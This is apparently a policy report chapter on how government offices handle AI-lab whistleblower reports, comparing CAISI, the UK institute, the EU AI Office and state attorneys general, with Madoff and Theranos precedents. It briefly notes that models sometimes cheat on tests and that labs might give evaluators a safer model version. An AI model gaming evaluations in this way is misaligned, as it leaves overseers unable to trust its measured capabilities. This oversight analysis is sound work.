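Secrecy caused problems even in this case. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complained that the government had left the public and most security experts to guess which cryptography was affected. NIST, which sets civilian cryptography standards, published a short statement on 3 December that named no algorithms. Experts offered hints and inferences instead. The head of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, advised people to assume that the two most common kinds of web encryption were affected. Another expert tried to work out what had been discovered from the algorithms that the NSA's guidance singled out.

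Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that security experts had to urge calm. Soghoian worried that frightened organisations would replace their encryption too quickly and break important systems. He also understood that the people who knew the details had promised to keep them secret and risked losing access to further information if they spoke.

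Soghoian's larger worry is that an agency might keep a weakness secret in order to use it. The NSA protects American communications but also breaks into foreign ones, and he asks whether it already knew about these weaknesses. He has no evidence that it did, and only people with access to classified information could say. The government has a process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it finds. He considers this process tilted towards secrecy and doubts that it applies to attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

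Still, the government warned the public within months, sooner than the companies expected. VandeHei regards this as good governance. The government may have acted quickly partly because several powerful companies knew about the problem and wanted to move fast. An employee who reports that a lab is hiding a dangerous result has no such allies. If officials classify their file on the report, the employee may never learn whether anyone acted, and most legislators won't know to ask. CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, so outsiders couldn't tell from its publications whether it had looked into the problem.

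Officials might leave a report unread even if they have no wish to hide it. Bullock and Arnold warned that without a clear chain of command, important information might be "underutilized or ignored". Such neglect is harder to notice when few people know that the report exists.

Even fewer people may soon be able to speak lawfully. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story, reports that the NSA is considering requiring clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies. It may also demand to see any significant findings first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such research at the agency's request. It isn't clear whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. If they became requirements, many of the researchers who understand the work best might no longer be able to take their concerns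 to a state office.

VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models and occasionally delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". He also thinks the NSA is the only federal agency able to test the leading models for dangers, which is hard to reconcile with CAISI's evaluations, although the NSA has far more staff. An employee who believed that officials had approved a dangerous model through this process would need a recipient outside it, and the inspector general might be the only one with the right to see the evidence.

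An office can keep the dangerous details secret without hiding that it has received a report. It could tell the insider when to expect a reply, and tell a second office that the report exists and what kind of danger it concerns. For the pathogen report, California's attorney general could keep a description of the test and the company's public statements, and ask CAISI to hold the transcript. SB 53 allows the attorney general to pass the report to the federal government, but the office would have to arrange the rest itself.

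## Independence from AI companies and from politicians

Splitting the pathogen report between two offices would help only if both were free to pursue it. An office is independent of a company if the company can't punish it for taking an insider seriously. It is independent of politicians if the people who appoint its head and set its budget can't decide what happens to a report based on whom it embarrasses.

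An office that lacks independence can usually avoid acting on a report without openly suppressing it. Its staff can put off an awkward question until the next scheduled call with the company, accept the first reassuring answer, or send a finding to superiors for approval that never comes. The insider who made the report can't tell whether this happened or the office checked the claim and found nothing. Political pressure can also lead an office to pursue a weak report because officials dislike the company.

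### Access that a company can withdraw

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute have access to unreleased models because companies agree to share them. Suppose a CAISI evaluator receives the pathogen report and asks the company for the internal test. If nobody outside the company knew about that test, the company will realise that an employee disclosed it. It may start looking for the employee, and its lawyers may ask why it shares models with an office that investigates it. The evaluator could lose access to this model and every later one, and could reasonably decide that pursuing one uncertain report isn't worth that risk.

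No company is publicly known to have cut off a technical body for this reason. But the evaluator may hold back without any threat from the company, so the lack of known cases isn't very reassuring.

A new administration can also change the terms of access. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI has renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI action plan.

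CAISI is industry's main point of contact in the federal government. That isn't a conflict of interest in itself, since many regulators have staff whose job is to talk to companies. A more awkward task, listed by SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science policy, is guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technologies by foreign governments. If CAISI confirmed that an American model could help a novice make a pathogen, it would give those governments a good argument for regulation. Transformer points to a similar tension in the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth. Partly for that reason, some members of Congress have considered moving the center to another department, such as Energy.

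Hiring private evaluators wouldn't necessarily help. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors that companies choose. An assessor who wants to be chosen again has much the same reason to be cautious as CAISI.

The EU AI Office is in a stronger position because a company can't lawfully withdraw access that the AI Act requires. The Office still wants some voluntary cooperation, for instance with its code of practice for general-purpose models, which Meta refused to sign in 2025. Attorneys general depend on the labs least, because they don't normally test models and can demand documents from a company that has stopped cooperating.

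### The case for a working relationship

A technical body on good terms with a company can sometimes get a problem fixed faster than an attorney general's office could by subpoena. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with another technique to take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI didn't need legal power for this, and attackers didn't learn about the flaws before they were fixed.

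A good relationship with a company may also protect an insider. If CAISI already tests the company's models for biological risk, it can add the insider's question to a routine evaluation, and the company may never suspect that anyone reported a concern. A subpoena that names a particular internal test is far more likely to expose the insider.

This argument is strong when the company wants to fix the problem. OpenAI had invited the testing, and a flaw that lets strangers take over customers' computers is bad for business. The pathogen report is different because a manager has already seen the result and called it acceptable. Fixing the problem might delay a release, and the company would have to admit that its judgement was wrong. A technical body that relies on goodwill has much less to offer in that case, and if it settles the matter privately, outsiders cannot tell whether it settled for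 too little.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security on 2 June 2026. The following week, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal reported that the instruction came amid growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

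Rivalry between offices may also have contributed. The order directed the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and it let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed this assigned a new group to work that CAISI was already doing.

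The halt was partial. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* covers a Chinese model that CAISI finished assessing on 8 July, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers another Chinese model. NIST described GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable model with publicly downloadable weights at its release, with hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February.

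These exceptions make the security explanation harder to accept in full. Officials have good reason to withhold details of how a model helps with a pathogen, but the government publicly reported that a freely available model was good at hacking. That information is probably more useful to attackers than a score for an American model whose maker can still restrict it. Officials may have thought the benefit was greater because the assessments help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, or they may have wanted to spare American companies embarrassment. The public evidence doesn't show which.

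Members of both parties objected. In a letter that his office released as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and the White House science office to let CAISI publish as much as possible. In August, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce secretary to justify the halt. He also complained that CAISI no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Those results seem unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, and the administration's own action plan directed CAISI to publish such evaluations where appropriate.

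The halt seems to have continued into the autumn. ABC News reported on 8 November that the center had stopped publishing its research, and the administration had not announced an end to the pause.

The missing reports matter to an insider because CAISI can't order a company to do anything, and the prospect of a bad public assessment was one of its few ways to pressure a company that disagreed with it. If CAISI now confirmed the pathogen report, it could tell the company and other officials, who could then decide to do nothing without the public hearing about it. The UK's AI Security Institute, which faces similar questions about hazardous information, published its own results on GLM-5.2 in July.

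### CAISI's changes of leadership

The center has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced him and left in July after three months.

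Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall resigned, but Khanna asked in a letter why the White House "abruptly ousted" both directors. According to Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, the Commerce Department confirmed Fall's departure but gave no details of the circumstances. His exit therefore does not prove interference. Burns's removal is much better evidence of it. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director and still held both jobs in November.

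Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that officials could change or soften findings to please the industry. Others think the arrangement could bring the center more influence and money, which is plausible because it has little of either. CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little effect on the government's decision to restrict Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

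This leaves insiders at different companies with different worries. The administration had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", so an Anthropic employee with an honest safety concern might fear that officials would use a disclosure to punish the company over something else. Employees at a company on better terms with the White House might fear that nobody would act on what they disclosed.

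A bill that Roll Call attributes to Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would establish CAISI in law, making the center harder to abolish. The president could probably still control the director and what the center publishes, unless the bill also protected the director from dismissal and gave the center a right to publish.

### Ministers and the UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so ministers can change its work without asking Parliament. When they renamed it in February 2025, they also said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. After that, an insider with evidence about either would have found the institute less interested. Ministers are not known to have given it anything like the American instruction to stop publishing.

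The same department also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. In July 2025, the technology secretary signed an agreement with OpenAI under which the company would explore investing in British data centres and share more technical information with the institute. This could improve the institute's access, but it could also make a dispute over an insider's report a problem for the officials handling the investment.

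Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, responded to the renaming by arguing that safety evaluation must be "insulated from industry partnerships". She was worried mainly about defence, where superficial checks might lead to the approval of systems that weren't ready. The renamed institute has since published unflattering findings about models from the companies it works with, which is evidence against the idea that it protects them. But the companies had allowed the tests that produced those findings, so the findings don't show how the institute would treat an accusation that a company had deceived it.

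The institute's closeness to government is both an advantage and a risk. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, so an urgent warning could reach the top of government within hours. But she would also know which companies the prime minister hoped to please, and that could influence the institute's response.

### The Commission's interest in trade

The EU AI Office doesn't depend on companies for access, but it is part of the European Commission, whose members also negotiate trade with the United States. The AI Act requires member states to let their national AI authorities work independently and without bias, but it doesn't give the AI Office similar independence from the Commission.

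Most of the frontier companies that the Office supervises are American, and an earlier case against Google suggests how this could matter. In September 2025, the Commission delayed a planned antitrust fine after its trade commissioner raised concerns about tariff talks with Washington. It still fined Google €2.95 billion a few days later, and Trump threatened a trade investigation in response. In December, after the Commission fined the social network X, the US government barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed Europe's digital rules.

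The Office's staff probably face little of this pressure when they first receive an insider's report. They can read it, ask follow-up questions and request documents without attracting much attention. The pressure would grow if they wanted to fine an American company or make it withdraw a model from the European market. A delay of a few days mattered little in a case about past conduct in online advertising, but it could matter a great deal if a company was about to release a dangerous model.

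### Attorneys general and elections

State attorneys general don't work for the president, who can't dismiss them. Voters elect them in 43 states, so in most of the country the governor can't dismiss them either. This protects disclosures well from the kind of instruction that CAISI received.

Some Republican attorneys general have used that freedom against their own party's president. When Congress considered overriding state AI laws in late 2025, Trump supported the idea, but 36 attorneys general, including Republicans, opposed it. Iowa's and Alabama's Republican attorneys general also pursued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, although OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a political committee supporting Trump.

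The president can still put pressure on a state attorney general. The Justice Department indicted New York's Letitia James in October 2025, weeks after Trump publicly called for action against her. A judge dismissed the charges the next month because the prosecutor's appointment was unlawful. Few attorneys general will face anything like this, but those who do may have less attention for a technical report about AI.

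Another problem with elections is that they encourage attorneys general to seek publicity. James, a Democrat, promised during her 2018 campaign to investigate Trump, and later sued him for inflating the value of his property. An appeal court upheld the finding that he was liable but threw out a penalty of roughly half a billion dollars as excessive. In Texas, Ken Paxton, a Republican, demanded documents from Media Matters, a liberal group that had published research critical of the social network X. A federal appeal court blocked the demand in 2025, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's journalism. James had a sounder case than Paxton, but the targets of both could claim that the action against them was politically motivated. OpenAI has already complained that California singled it out.

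The timing of California's case against OpenAI doesn't clearly show whether politics influenced it. Attorney General Rob Bonta, a Democrat, was running for re-election in November 2026. His office announced its investigation and served the subpoena during the campaign, when both would bring useful publicity, but it didn't sue until almost two weeks after the election. If Bonta had mainly wanted publicity, his office would probably have sued in October.

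Even if the case is good, an attorney general announcing an investigation can harm insiders by revealing details that only a few employees knew, which may identify them. A report about children harmed by a chatbot is also much easier to explain to voters than one about a test with the wrong limit on computing power, so an attorney general may take longer to act on the report about the test, even if the danger is far greater.

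Companies can also try to influence an attorney general's office directly. Eric Lipton reported in the New York Times investigation *Lobbyists, Bearing Gifts, Pursue Attorneys General* (2014) that Missouri Attorney General Chris Koster, then a Democrat, pulled his office out of a multistate investigation of 5-Hour Energy after the company's lawyer spoke to him at a meeting. In 2013, Donald Trump's foundation gave $25,000 to a group supporting Florida's Republican attorney general, Pam Bondi, while her office was reviewing complaints about Trump University. Florida took no action against the university. Trump and Bondi denied any connection, and a Florida prosecutor later found too little evidence for a bribery case.

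AI companies have far more money than an energy-drink maker. In 2025, Meta set up a political committee to support candidates for state office in California, and investors and executives from other AI companies put more than $100 million into a national one. Neither is known to have influenced an attorney general. But the fear that a company will pay for an opponent's advertising may be enough to affect a candidate who receives no donation.

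California also has a lot to lose if AI companies leave. When Bonta's office was deciding whether to accept OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, Sam Altman said he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave the state if sued. The reassurance shows that both men knew such a threat was possible. Bonta accepted the restructuring with conditions and sued the company a year later, so California's economic interest did not give OpenAI immunity. In a smaller case in Texas, Paxton's office obtained a settlement in 2024 from Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, over its claims about how rarely its medical AI made serious mistakes.

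A case can also change direction when voters elect a new attorney general. In 2019, Wisconsin's new Democratic attorney general, Josh Kaul, withdrew the state from a lawsuit against the Affordable Care Act that his Republican predecessor had joined. Virginia's Jason Miyares, a Republican, reversed the state's position in a Supreme Court abortion case within a week of taking office in 2022. Both disputes divided the parties far more sharply than AI safety does, so a fraud case against a lab would be more likely to survive the change. Still, an investigation of a complicated report could easily outlast an attorney general's term, and a successor might have promised voters to be friendlier to the industry.

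### The reports most at risk at each office

A report to CAISI is most vulnerable when it concerns an unreleased American model whose maker denies that there is a problem. The company could refuse CAISI access to the model, and the administration could keep any finding from the public. Both obstacles would be smaller for a report about a Chinese model, but few insiders protected by American law have such a report to make.

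The UK institute is probably worst placed to handle a report that the company misled it, for instance by giving it a safer version of a model to test. To pursue that report, the institute would have to accuse a partner of bad faith and then ask that partner for the evidence. It could handle the pathogen report more comfortably, as a question about what the model can do.

Political pressure on the EU AI Office is likely to be greatest after its staff have confirmed a report, if the remedy would stop a large American company from launching a product during a trade dispute. An insider who writes to the Office's inbox might get prompt replies for months without the Office issuing an order.

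Of the possible recipients, an attorney general has the least to fear from a company withdrawing its cooperation. But the office is most likely to neglect an accurate warning about a danger that has hurt nobody, involves no lie and takes an hour to explain. If the company is also a large employer in the state, the attorney general has little to gain from pursuing the warning before an election, and voters won't know that anyone reported the danger.

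## What happens when a report reaches an office that cannot evaluate it

An attorney general who is willing to confront an AI company can still mishandle a report if nobody in the office understands what it means. The resulting decision usually looks reasonable to everyone who works there.

### How a report goes wrong

The office may dismiss a true warning even after looking into it. An official who receives a letter about pathogens is more likely to ask the company about it than to ignore it, but may accept a confident technical answer because he or she doesn't know what to ask next. The office then records that it looked into the concern and the company resolved it.

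An office that cannot evaluate a report may also pursue a false one. Because models sometimes cheat on tests, an honest insider who sees only an alarming score could report a skill that the model doesn't have. A lawyer who trusts the score might spend months investigating, and the office would probably be more sceptical of the next insider who called.

Staff who can't distinguish an emergency from a routine complaint will tend to handle both in order of arrival. They may not open a warning about a release planned for next week until the week after the release.

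An office may forward a report to another that is no better able to evaluate it, because forwarding is quick and looks responsible. California's hotline staff would have this problem with a danger that breaks no law. Information is also lost each time a report is forwarded, since the new reader may have only a summary by someone who didn't understand the original.

Asking outside experts for help can spread sensitive details. An official who emails a transcript to three university biologists to find out whether it is dangerous has made three more copies before knowing the answer. The official's questions can also reveal who made the report if only four people at the company saw the test.

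### One report sent to four offices

In a hypothetical case, a safety employee in San Francisco tests models for biological risk at a large frontier developer. The company has just published its risk assessment for a model it will release in three weeks. The assessment describes two tests in which the model gave novices little help with making a pathogen. The employee knows of a third test in which the model helped novices a lot, and has a one-page summary of the results and a message from a manager saying to leave them out.

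The employee doesn't know whether the manager wanted to hide a bad result or had found a real fault in the test, such as "novices" who turned out to have laboratory training.

When the employee calls the California attorney general's hotline, the report first reaches someone whose job is to pass it on. That person might send it to the health department because it mentions "biological", or to the Office of Emergency Services because it mentions "AI". With luck, it goes to one of the attorney general's own lawyers, who can, in an afternoon, compare the assessment with the summary, see that the third test is missing, and recognise a possible false or misleading statement under SB 53.

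The lawyer may also have a colleague to ask. Ganz and Koch reported in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the office had announced it was hiring an AI expert. That should help, though an AI expert won't necessarily know how to judge an experiment with novices in a biology laboratory.

The report stalls when the company replies that the third test was invalid and encloses two pages about the participants. The lawyer can't tell whether the fault explains the result, and so can't tell whether the company misled the public or sensibly left out bad data. The company would probably release the model before the office found a biologist to help. The law is uncertain too. Ganz and Koch point out that companies have to report an assessment of catastrophic risk, but not the specifics of any risk, and needn't update the assessment when they discover a new risk. Unless the company's framework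 promised to report every test, the state would have to show that the omission made the published assessment misleading.

CAISI has no channel built for insiders, so the employee might send the report to a general address or to an evaluator they know. It would then reach a competent reader fairly quickly. An evaluator would want to know how many people took part in the study, what they had to do, and how a comparison group did. If CAISI lacked the right biologist, it could ask a partner agency for one.

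But the manager's explanation and the underlying data are inside the company. CAISI can only ask for them, and asking would reveal that somebody had talked. If the company declined, CAISI could write a well-informed memo to its superiors in the Commerce Department, but the report would stall there until an official with powers CAISI lacks chose to use them. Because the administration has halted most of CAISI's public reports, people outside government would be less likely to hear about the memo.

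If the UK AI Security Institute already has the model for testing before release, its staff can add a biological test without telling the company why. A proper study with novices would take too long, so they would probably question the model themselves or use an automated test, neither of which is quite the same as a novice study. If they find that the model is as capable as the third test suggested, they will have confirmed the danger, but they still won't know what the company believed when it wrote the assessment.

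The institute would take its result to the company. If the company replied that its safeguards were good enough, the institute could dispute that and tell ministers, but it couldn't make the company wait. The employee would also have taken a bigger legal risk by going to a foreign agency, because California's whistleblower statutes probably don't cover reports to one.

A report to the EU AI Office goes to the three people who run its inbox. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's commentary *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), they need the insider's consent before they share identifying information with third parties. The commentary also quotes the Office's invitation to report activities that could endanger health, so the insider needn't be certain that the company has broken the AI Act.

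They could pass the substance of the report to the safety unit. Its specialists could use the inbox to ask the most important question, which is who took part in the third test, whereas they might be unable to reach an anonymous hotline caller again. The Office could then demand the test data from the company and, if necessary, access to the model.

Lack of time is the most likely reason for the report to stall here. AIWI notes that the Office's three-month target for feedback can stretch to six months, and the release is in three weeks. The company could also dispute the Office's power over an unreleased model. If the model did go on sale in Europe, the Office could keep working on the case and require changes afterwards.

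### A simple calculation

A rough calculation can separate the two weaknesses behind these delays. We assume that the chance of a true report leading to useful action is the chance that the office understands it times the chance that the office can then act. All the numbers are invented.

| Recipient | Chance it understands | Chance it can then act | Chance of useful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal office | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
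| Technical body | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| The two joined | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Legal office, when the company has broken no law | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

Joining the offices does much more than sending the same report to each of them. If the employee reported to both and the offices did not share information, the chance that at least one would act usefully would be 1 − (0.76 × 0.82), or about 0.38, assuming independent outcomes. The figure for joined offices is nearly twice as high because the people with legal power can use the technical staff's understanding.

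Because the calculation multiplies the two chances, improving the lower one raises the result more. If the legal office doubled its chance of understanding the report to 0.6, its result would double to 0.48, while perfect legal powers would raise it only to 0.30. Perfect understanding would raise the technical body's result only from 0.18 to 0.20. On these numbers, an attorney general should hire scientists before asking for bigger penalties, and more scientists would do little to improve how CAISI handles a report like this one.

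When the company has broken no law, the legal office does worse than the technical body. The joined offices also lose most of their advantage. If their chance of acting also fell to 0.2, they would score 0.18, the same as the technical body alone. They might do somewhat better in practice, since a company could give way to scientific argument and pointed legal questions together when it would have resisted either alone.

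The model leaves out time, so an office that reaches the right answer a month after the release scores as well as one that reaches it a week before. It also leaves out false reports, so it doesn't count the trouble a good reader saves by recognising them. It assumes that joined offices pass reports to each other perfectly. If the handover failed three times in ten, the 0.72 figure would fall to about 0.50.

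The two chances may also affect each other. A company might show CAISI less if it expected everything to go to an attorney general, and then 0.9 would be too high for the pair. The model also leaves out the chance that the employee reports at all, which might depend on whether people in the labs think the office is competent.

### Madoff and the SEC

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, had strong legal powers but failed to understand one of the best tips it ever received. The tip concerned Bernard Madoff, who ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. After he confessed in December 2008, the agency's inspector general searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people to find out how the SEC had missed the fraud.

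Harry Markopolos, an investment analyst in Boston, sent the SEC versions of the same complaint about Bernard Madoff in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. The last called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely" and listed about 30 warning signs, such as impossibly steady returns and an unrealistic volume of claimed options trades. The SEC's inspector general counted six substantive complaints from various sources between 1992 and 2008 and concluded that a competent investigation of them would have uncovered the fraud (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*).

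At least one SEC office understood what Markopolos had sent. At the hearing recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), Kotz said the Boston staff were very impressed by the complaint and wanted an investigation. They sent it to New York because Madoff was there and the agency worried about offices hoarding cases. The head of the Boston office emailed the head of the New York office to stress the complaint's importance, and the Boston staff later checked that someone had taken it on. Kotz thought they would probably have found the fraud if they had kept the case.

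Nobody on the New York team had investigated a Ponzi scheme before. Benefits Canada, quoting Kotz's full report, describes a lead attorney who had recently finished law school and had joined the SEC 19 months before getting the case. The team spent most of its effort on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser, a question that lawyers know how to answer. It turned down Markopolos's offers of more evidence and distrusted him, partly because he wasn't an insider and had mentioned a reward, although he could have earned the reward only for reporting a different offence, which he considered unlikely.

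The SEC team asked a body that oversaw brokers whether Madoff held any options on a particular date. The body said he did not, which should have alarmed anyone who understood the complaint, but the team did not follow up. In an earlier examination, other SEC staff had drafted a letter asking for independent records of Madoff's trades but never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review. Someone who understood the accusation would have realized that if it was true, there would be very little data.

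The SEC's international office could have answered questions about Madoff's supposed trading in Europe, but the staff investigating him didn't ask. Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, found no corruption or improper pressure from above, and he told senators that many of the junior staff had worked hard. An office can therefore be honest, independent and hardworking and still fail to evaluate a report properly.

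The SEC also seems not to have known that it was failing. The law firm Cooley notes that the staff attorney received the agency's highest performance rating, in part for her ability to understand the complex issues of the Madoff investigation.

An investigation that misses wrongdoing can be worse than no investigation, because it gives people false reassurance. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him. A sophisticated hedge-fund professional told Kotz that he had seen Markopolos's complaint, assumed the SEC would have checked it, and so felt sure that Madoff wasn't running a Ponzi scheme. An AI company could similarly use an attorney general's closed inquiry to reassure customers and its own worried staff.

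Much of this also applies to an attorney general's office that receives a technical report about AI. The office would have strong powers and able lawyers, but they would be tempted to investigate the part they understood. In the invented case, they might spend months on whether the company had filed its assessment on time.

AI disclosures are harder to check than Madoff's story in one respect, because usually nobody outside an AI company has a copy of its internal test results. Independent firms kept records of securities trades, so the SEC could have checked Madoff's story with a phone call. The nearest substitute for an AI company's records is to run the test again. An attorney general is also less likely than the SEC to have the right expert on staff.

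AI risk reports should be easier to handle in other respects. Markopolos was an outsider, one of two definite outsiders among the 30 whistleblowers that Beri and Baker studied, and he relied largely on inferences about Madoff's trading. A safety employee would have internal documents, and an office couldn't dismiss them as a stranger. The number of reports should also be manageable, because only a few companies train frontier models. The SEC's head of enforcement told the Senate Banking Committee that the agency received more than 700,000 tips and complaints a year.

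Madoff is still a single case, and investigators studied it because it was a disaster. We can't use it to estimate how often generalist lawyers get a difficult technical report right.

### Theranos and the laboratory regulator

Theranos, a Californian startup, claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Erika Cheung, who worked in its laboratory until spring 2014, wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) in September 2015 to complain that its tests were unreliable. Fortune (2016) describes CMS, which is best known for running public health insurance, as the primary federal regulator of clinical laboratories.

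CMS finished inspecting the laboratory on 20 November 2015. In a letter to the company the following March, CMS (2016) called the visit a "recertification and complaint survey", meaning it was partly routine and partly a response to a complaint. The letter doesn't identify who complained. Journalists later linked the inspection to Cheung, but some inspection might have taken place without her.

In January 2016 CMS told Theranos that failings in its blood-cell testing put patients in immediate jeopardy, and gave it ten days to respond. Fortune later reported that inspectors had found the laboratory kept testing patients despite erratic results from its quality checks, and that over six months 81 patients had received results without adequate quality control.

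Theranos sent a long technical reply, and CMS rejected it. For several problems, Theranos said it expected no effect on patients, and CMS objected that the company hadn't explained how it knew. The reply also cited documents that Theranos hadn't included.

One exchange between Theranos and CMS concerned troponin, a protein that doctors measure to diagnose heart attacks. Laboratories test identical samples so that regulators can compare their results, and Theranos said no similar machines had produced results to compare with its own. CMS replied that Theranos should then have used the results of all participating laboratories. By that standard, four of Theranos's five troponin results were unacceptable.

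The lawyer in the invented case would not be able to evaluate an answer like this. A company gives a plausible reason why an awkward result doesn't count, and only a reader who knows the subject well can see what is wrong with it. A generalist at CMS might have accepted the reply and closed the file.

In a statement that KQED published, Theranos said CMS had made no findings on several allegations in the press, including cheating in the comparison tests and a reported complaint to CMS about deleted quality-control data. The absence of a finding doesn't mean that an allegation was false. An insider can be right about a danger even if an expert regulator doesn't confirm every detail, so a recipient has good reason not to dismiss a report over one claim it can't verify.

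According to The Scientist's *Theranos in Hot Water with CMS*, CMS settled for $30,000 and agreed not to revoke the company's operating certificates. Theranos agreed not to own or run a clinical laboratory for two years, which mattered far more for patients than the small penalty.

Of the recipients of AI reports, the EU AI Office looks most like CMS. Both employ specialists, have a legal right to see the evidence, and can require changes. The comparison supports the high figure for joined offices in the calculation, though one success can't establish how high it should be.

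CMS also had advantages that no AI office has yet. Congress passed the main law on laboratory quality in 1988, and detailed rules under it specify how laboratories must check their work. An evaluator who doubts an AI company's excuse for leaving out a test has far fewer agreed rules to cite. CMS inspectors could also look at records of tests on real patients, whereas the case for delaying a model that might help someone make a pathogen rests on a prediction. CMS still took about six months from Cheung's complaint to propose sanctions, and in the invented case the model would have been in use for most of that time.

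### What AI insiders say they want

Evidence about what AI insiders want from a recipient is thin, and much of it comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), including the 2025 survey in which no respondent had much confidence in government.

That unanimous result is hard to weigh because Ganz and Koch don't give the number of respondents. People who answer a whistleblowing charity's survey are also probably more worried than their colleagues. And the question asked about understanding and action together, so the answers don't show which the respondents doubted.

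AIWI quoted two anonymous insiders at frontier companies when it welcomed the EU AI Office's new inbox. One wanted a dedicated channel where people could feel certain that sharing information was "both authorized and appropriate". The other thought such a channel would make whistleblowing more routine. Both comments are about permission to report more than the recipient's technical skill. AIWI had advised on the inbox's policies, so it may have picked comments that suited the occasion.

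An open letter from June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, is better evidence in one way, because anyone can count the signatures. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, though people who choose to sign a public letter aren't a representative sample either. They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower law didn't cover risks that were still legal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). They asked companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators, and with an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Apparently they didn't want to depend on regulators alone.

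A newer survey, which AIWI designed with Coventry University, may provide better data. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosure. It includes questions that only someone inside a lab should be able to answer, to keep out impostors. Every question is optional, so the results will be hard to interpret unless AIWI publishes how many people answered each one.

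People outside the labs have similar doubts. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 national-security experts. According to Cybersecurity Dive, one of the main findings was that the US government can't verify frontier labs' claims. The experts also worried that relying on the industry for expertise would let companies influence their own regulation. The survey didn't directly measure what insiders want, but it suggests that their low confidence in government isn't just a misunderstanding.

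Insiders sometimes get results from a specialised regulator. AIWI's collection of 22 cases from AI and other large technology companies includes someone whose safety reports to US regulators contributed to a recall of 2 million vehicles. Car-safety regulators employ engineers and can order recalls, so they could both evaluate the reports and act on them. The collection can't show how often such reports succeed, because AIWI looked for people who had spoken up and made a difference.

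Whistleblowers in other industries often report to more than one recipient. Half of those in Beri and Baker's sample made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and more than 80% made their last report to someone outside it. An AI insider who gets no sensible answer from one office may therefore try several others and then a journalist, sending the same hazardous transcript each time.

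## Ways to join legal power to technical skill

An insider wouldn't need to try several offices if the first one could both understand the report and act on it. An attorney general could gain some of the necessary technical skill by hiring experts. Other arrangements need an agreement between governments, a new office or an act of Congress.

### Technologists in an attorney general's office

An attorney general can employ technologists who know how to read an AI company's test results. A technologist could read a disclosure the day it arrived, decide with a lawyer how urgent it was, and help write the demand for documents. In the invented case of the missing third test, the office would then request the participants' backgrounds, the raw scores and earlier drafts of the risk assessment in its first demand. It would not need to give another agency a copy of the dangerous transcript.

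Some enforcement agencies already have technical staff. California's attorney general has announced that the office is hiring an AI expert, and New York's attorney general has employed data scientists for years. The Federal Trade Commission set up an Office of Technology in 2023 to help its investigators. Much of these teams' work concerns products already on sale, which investigators can examine themselves, but a technologist in a state office would still have no access to an unreleased model.

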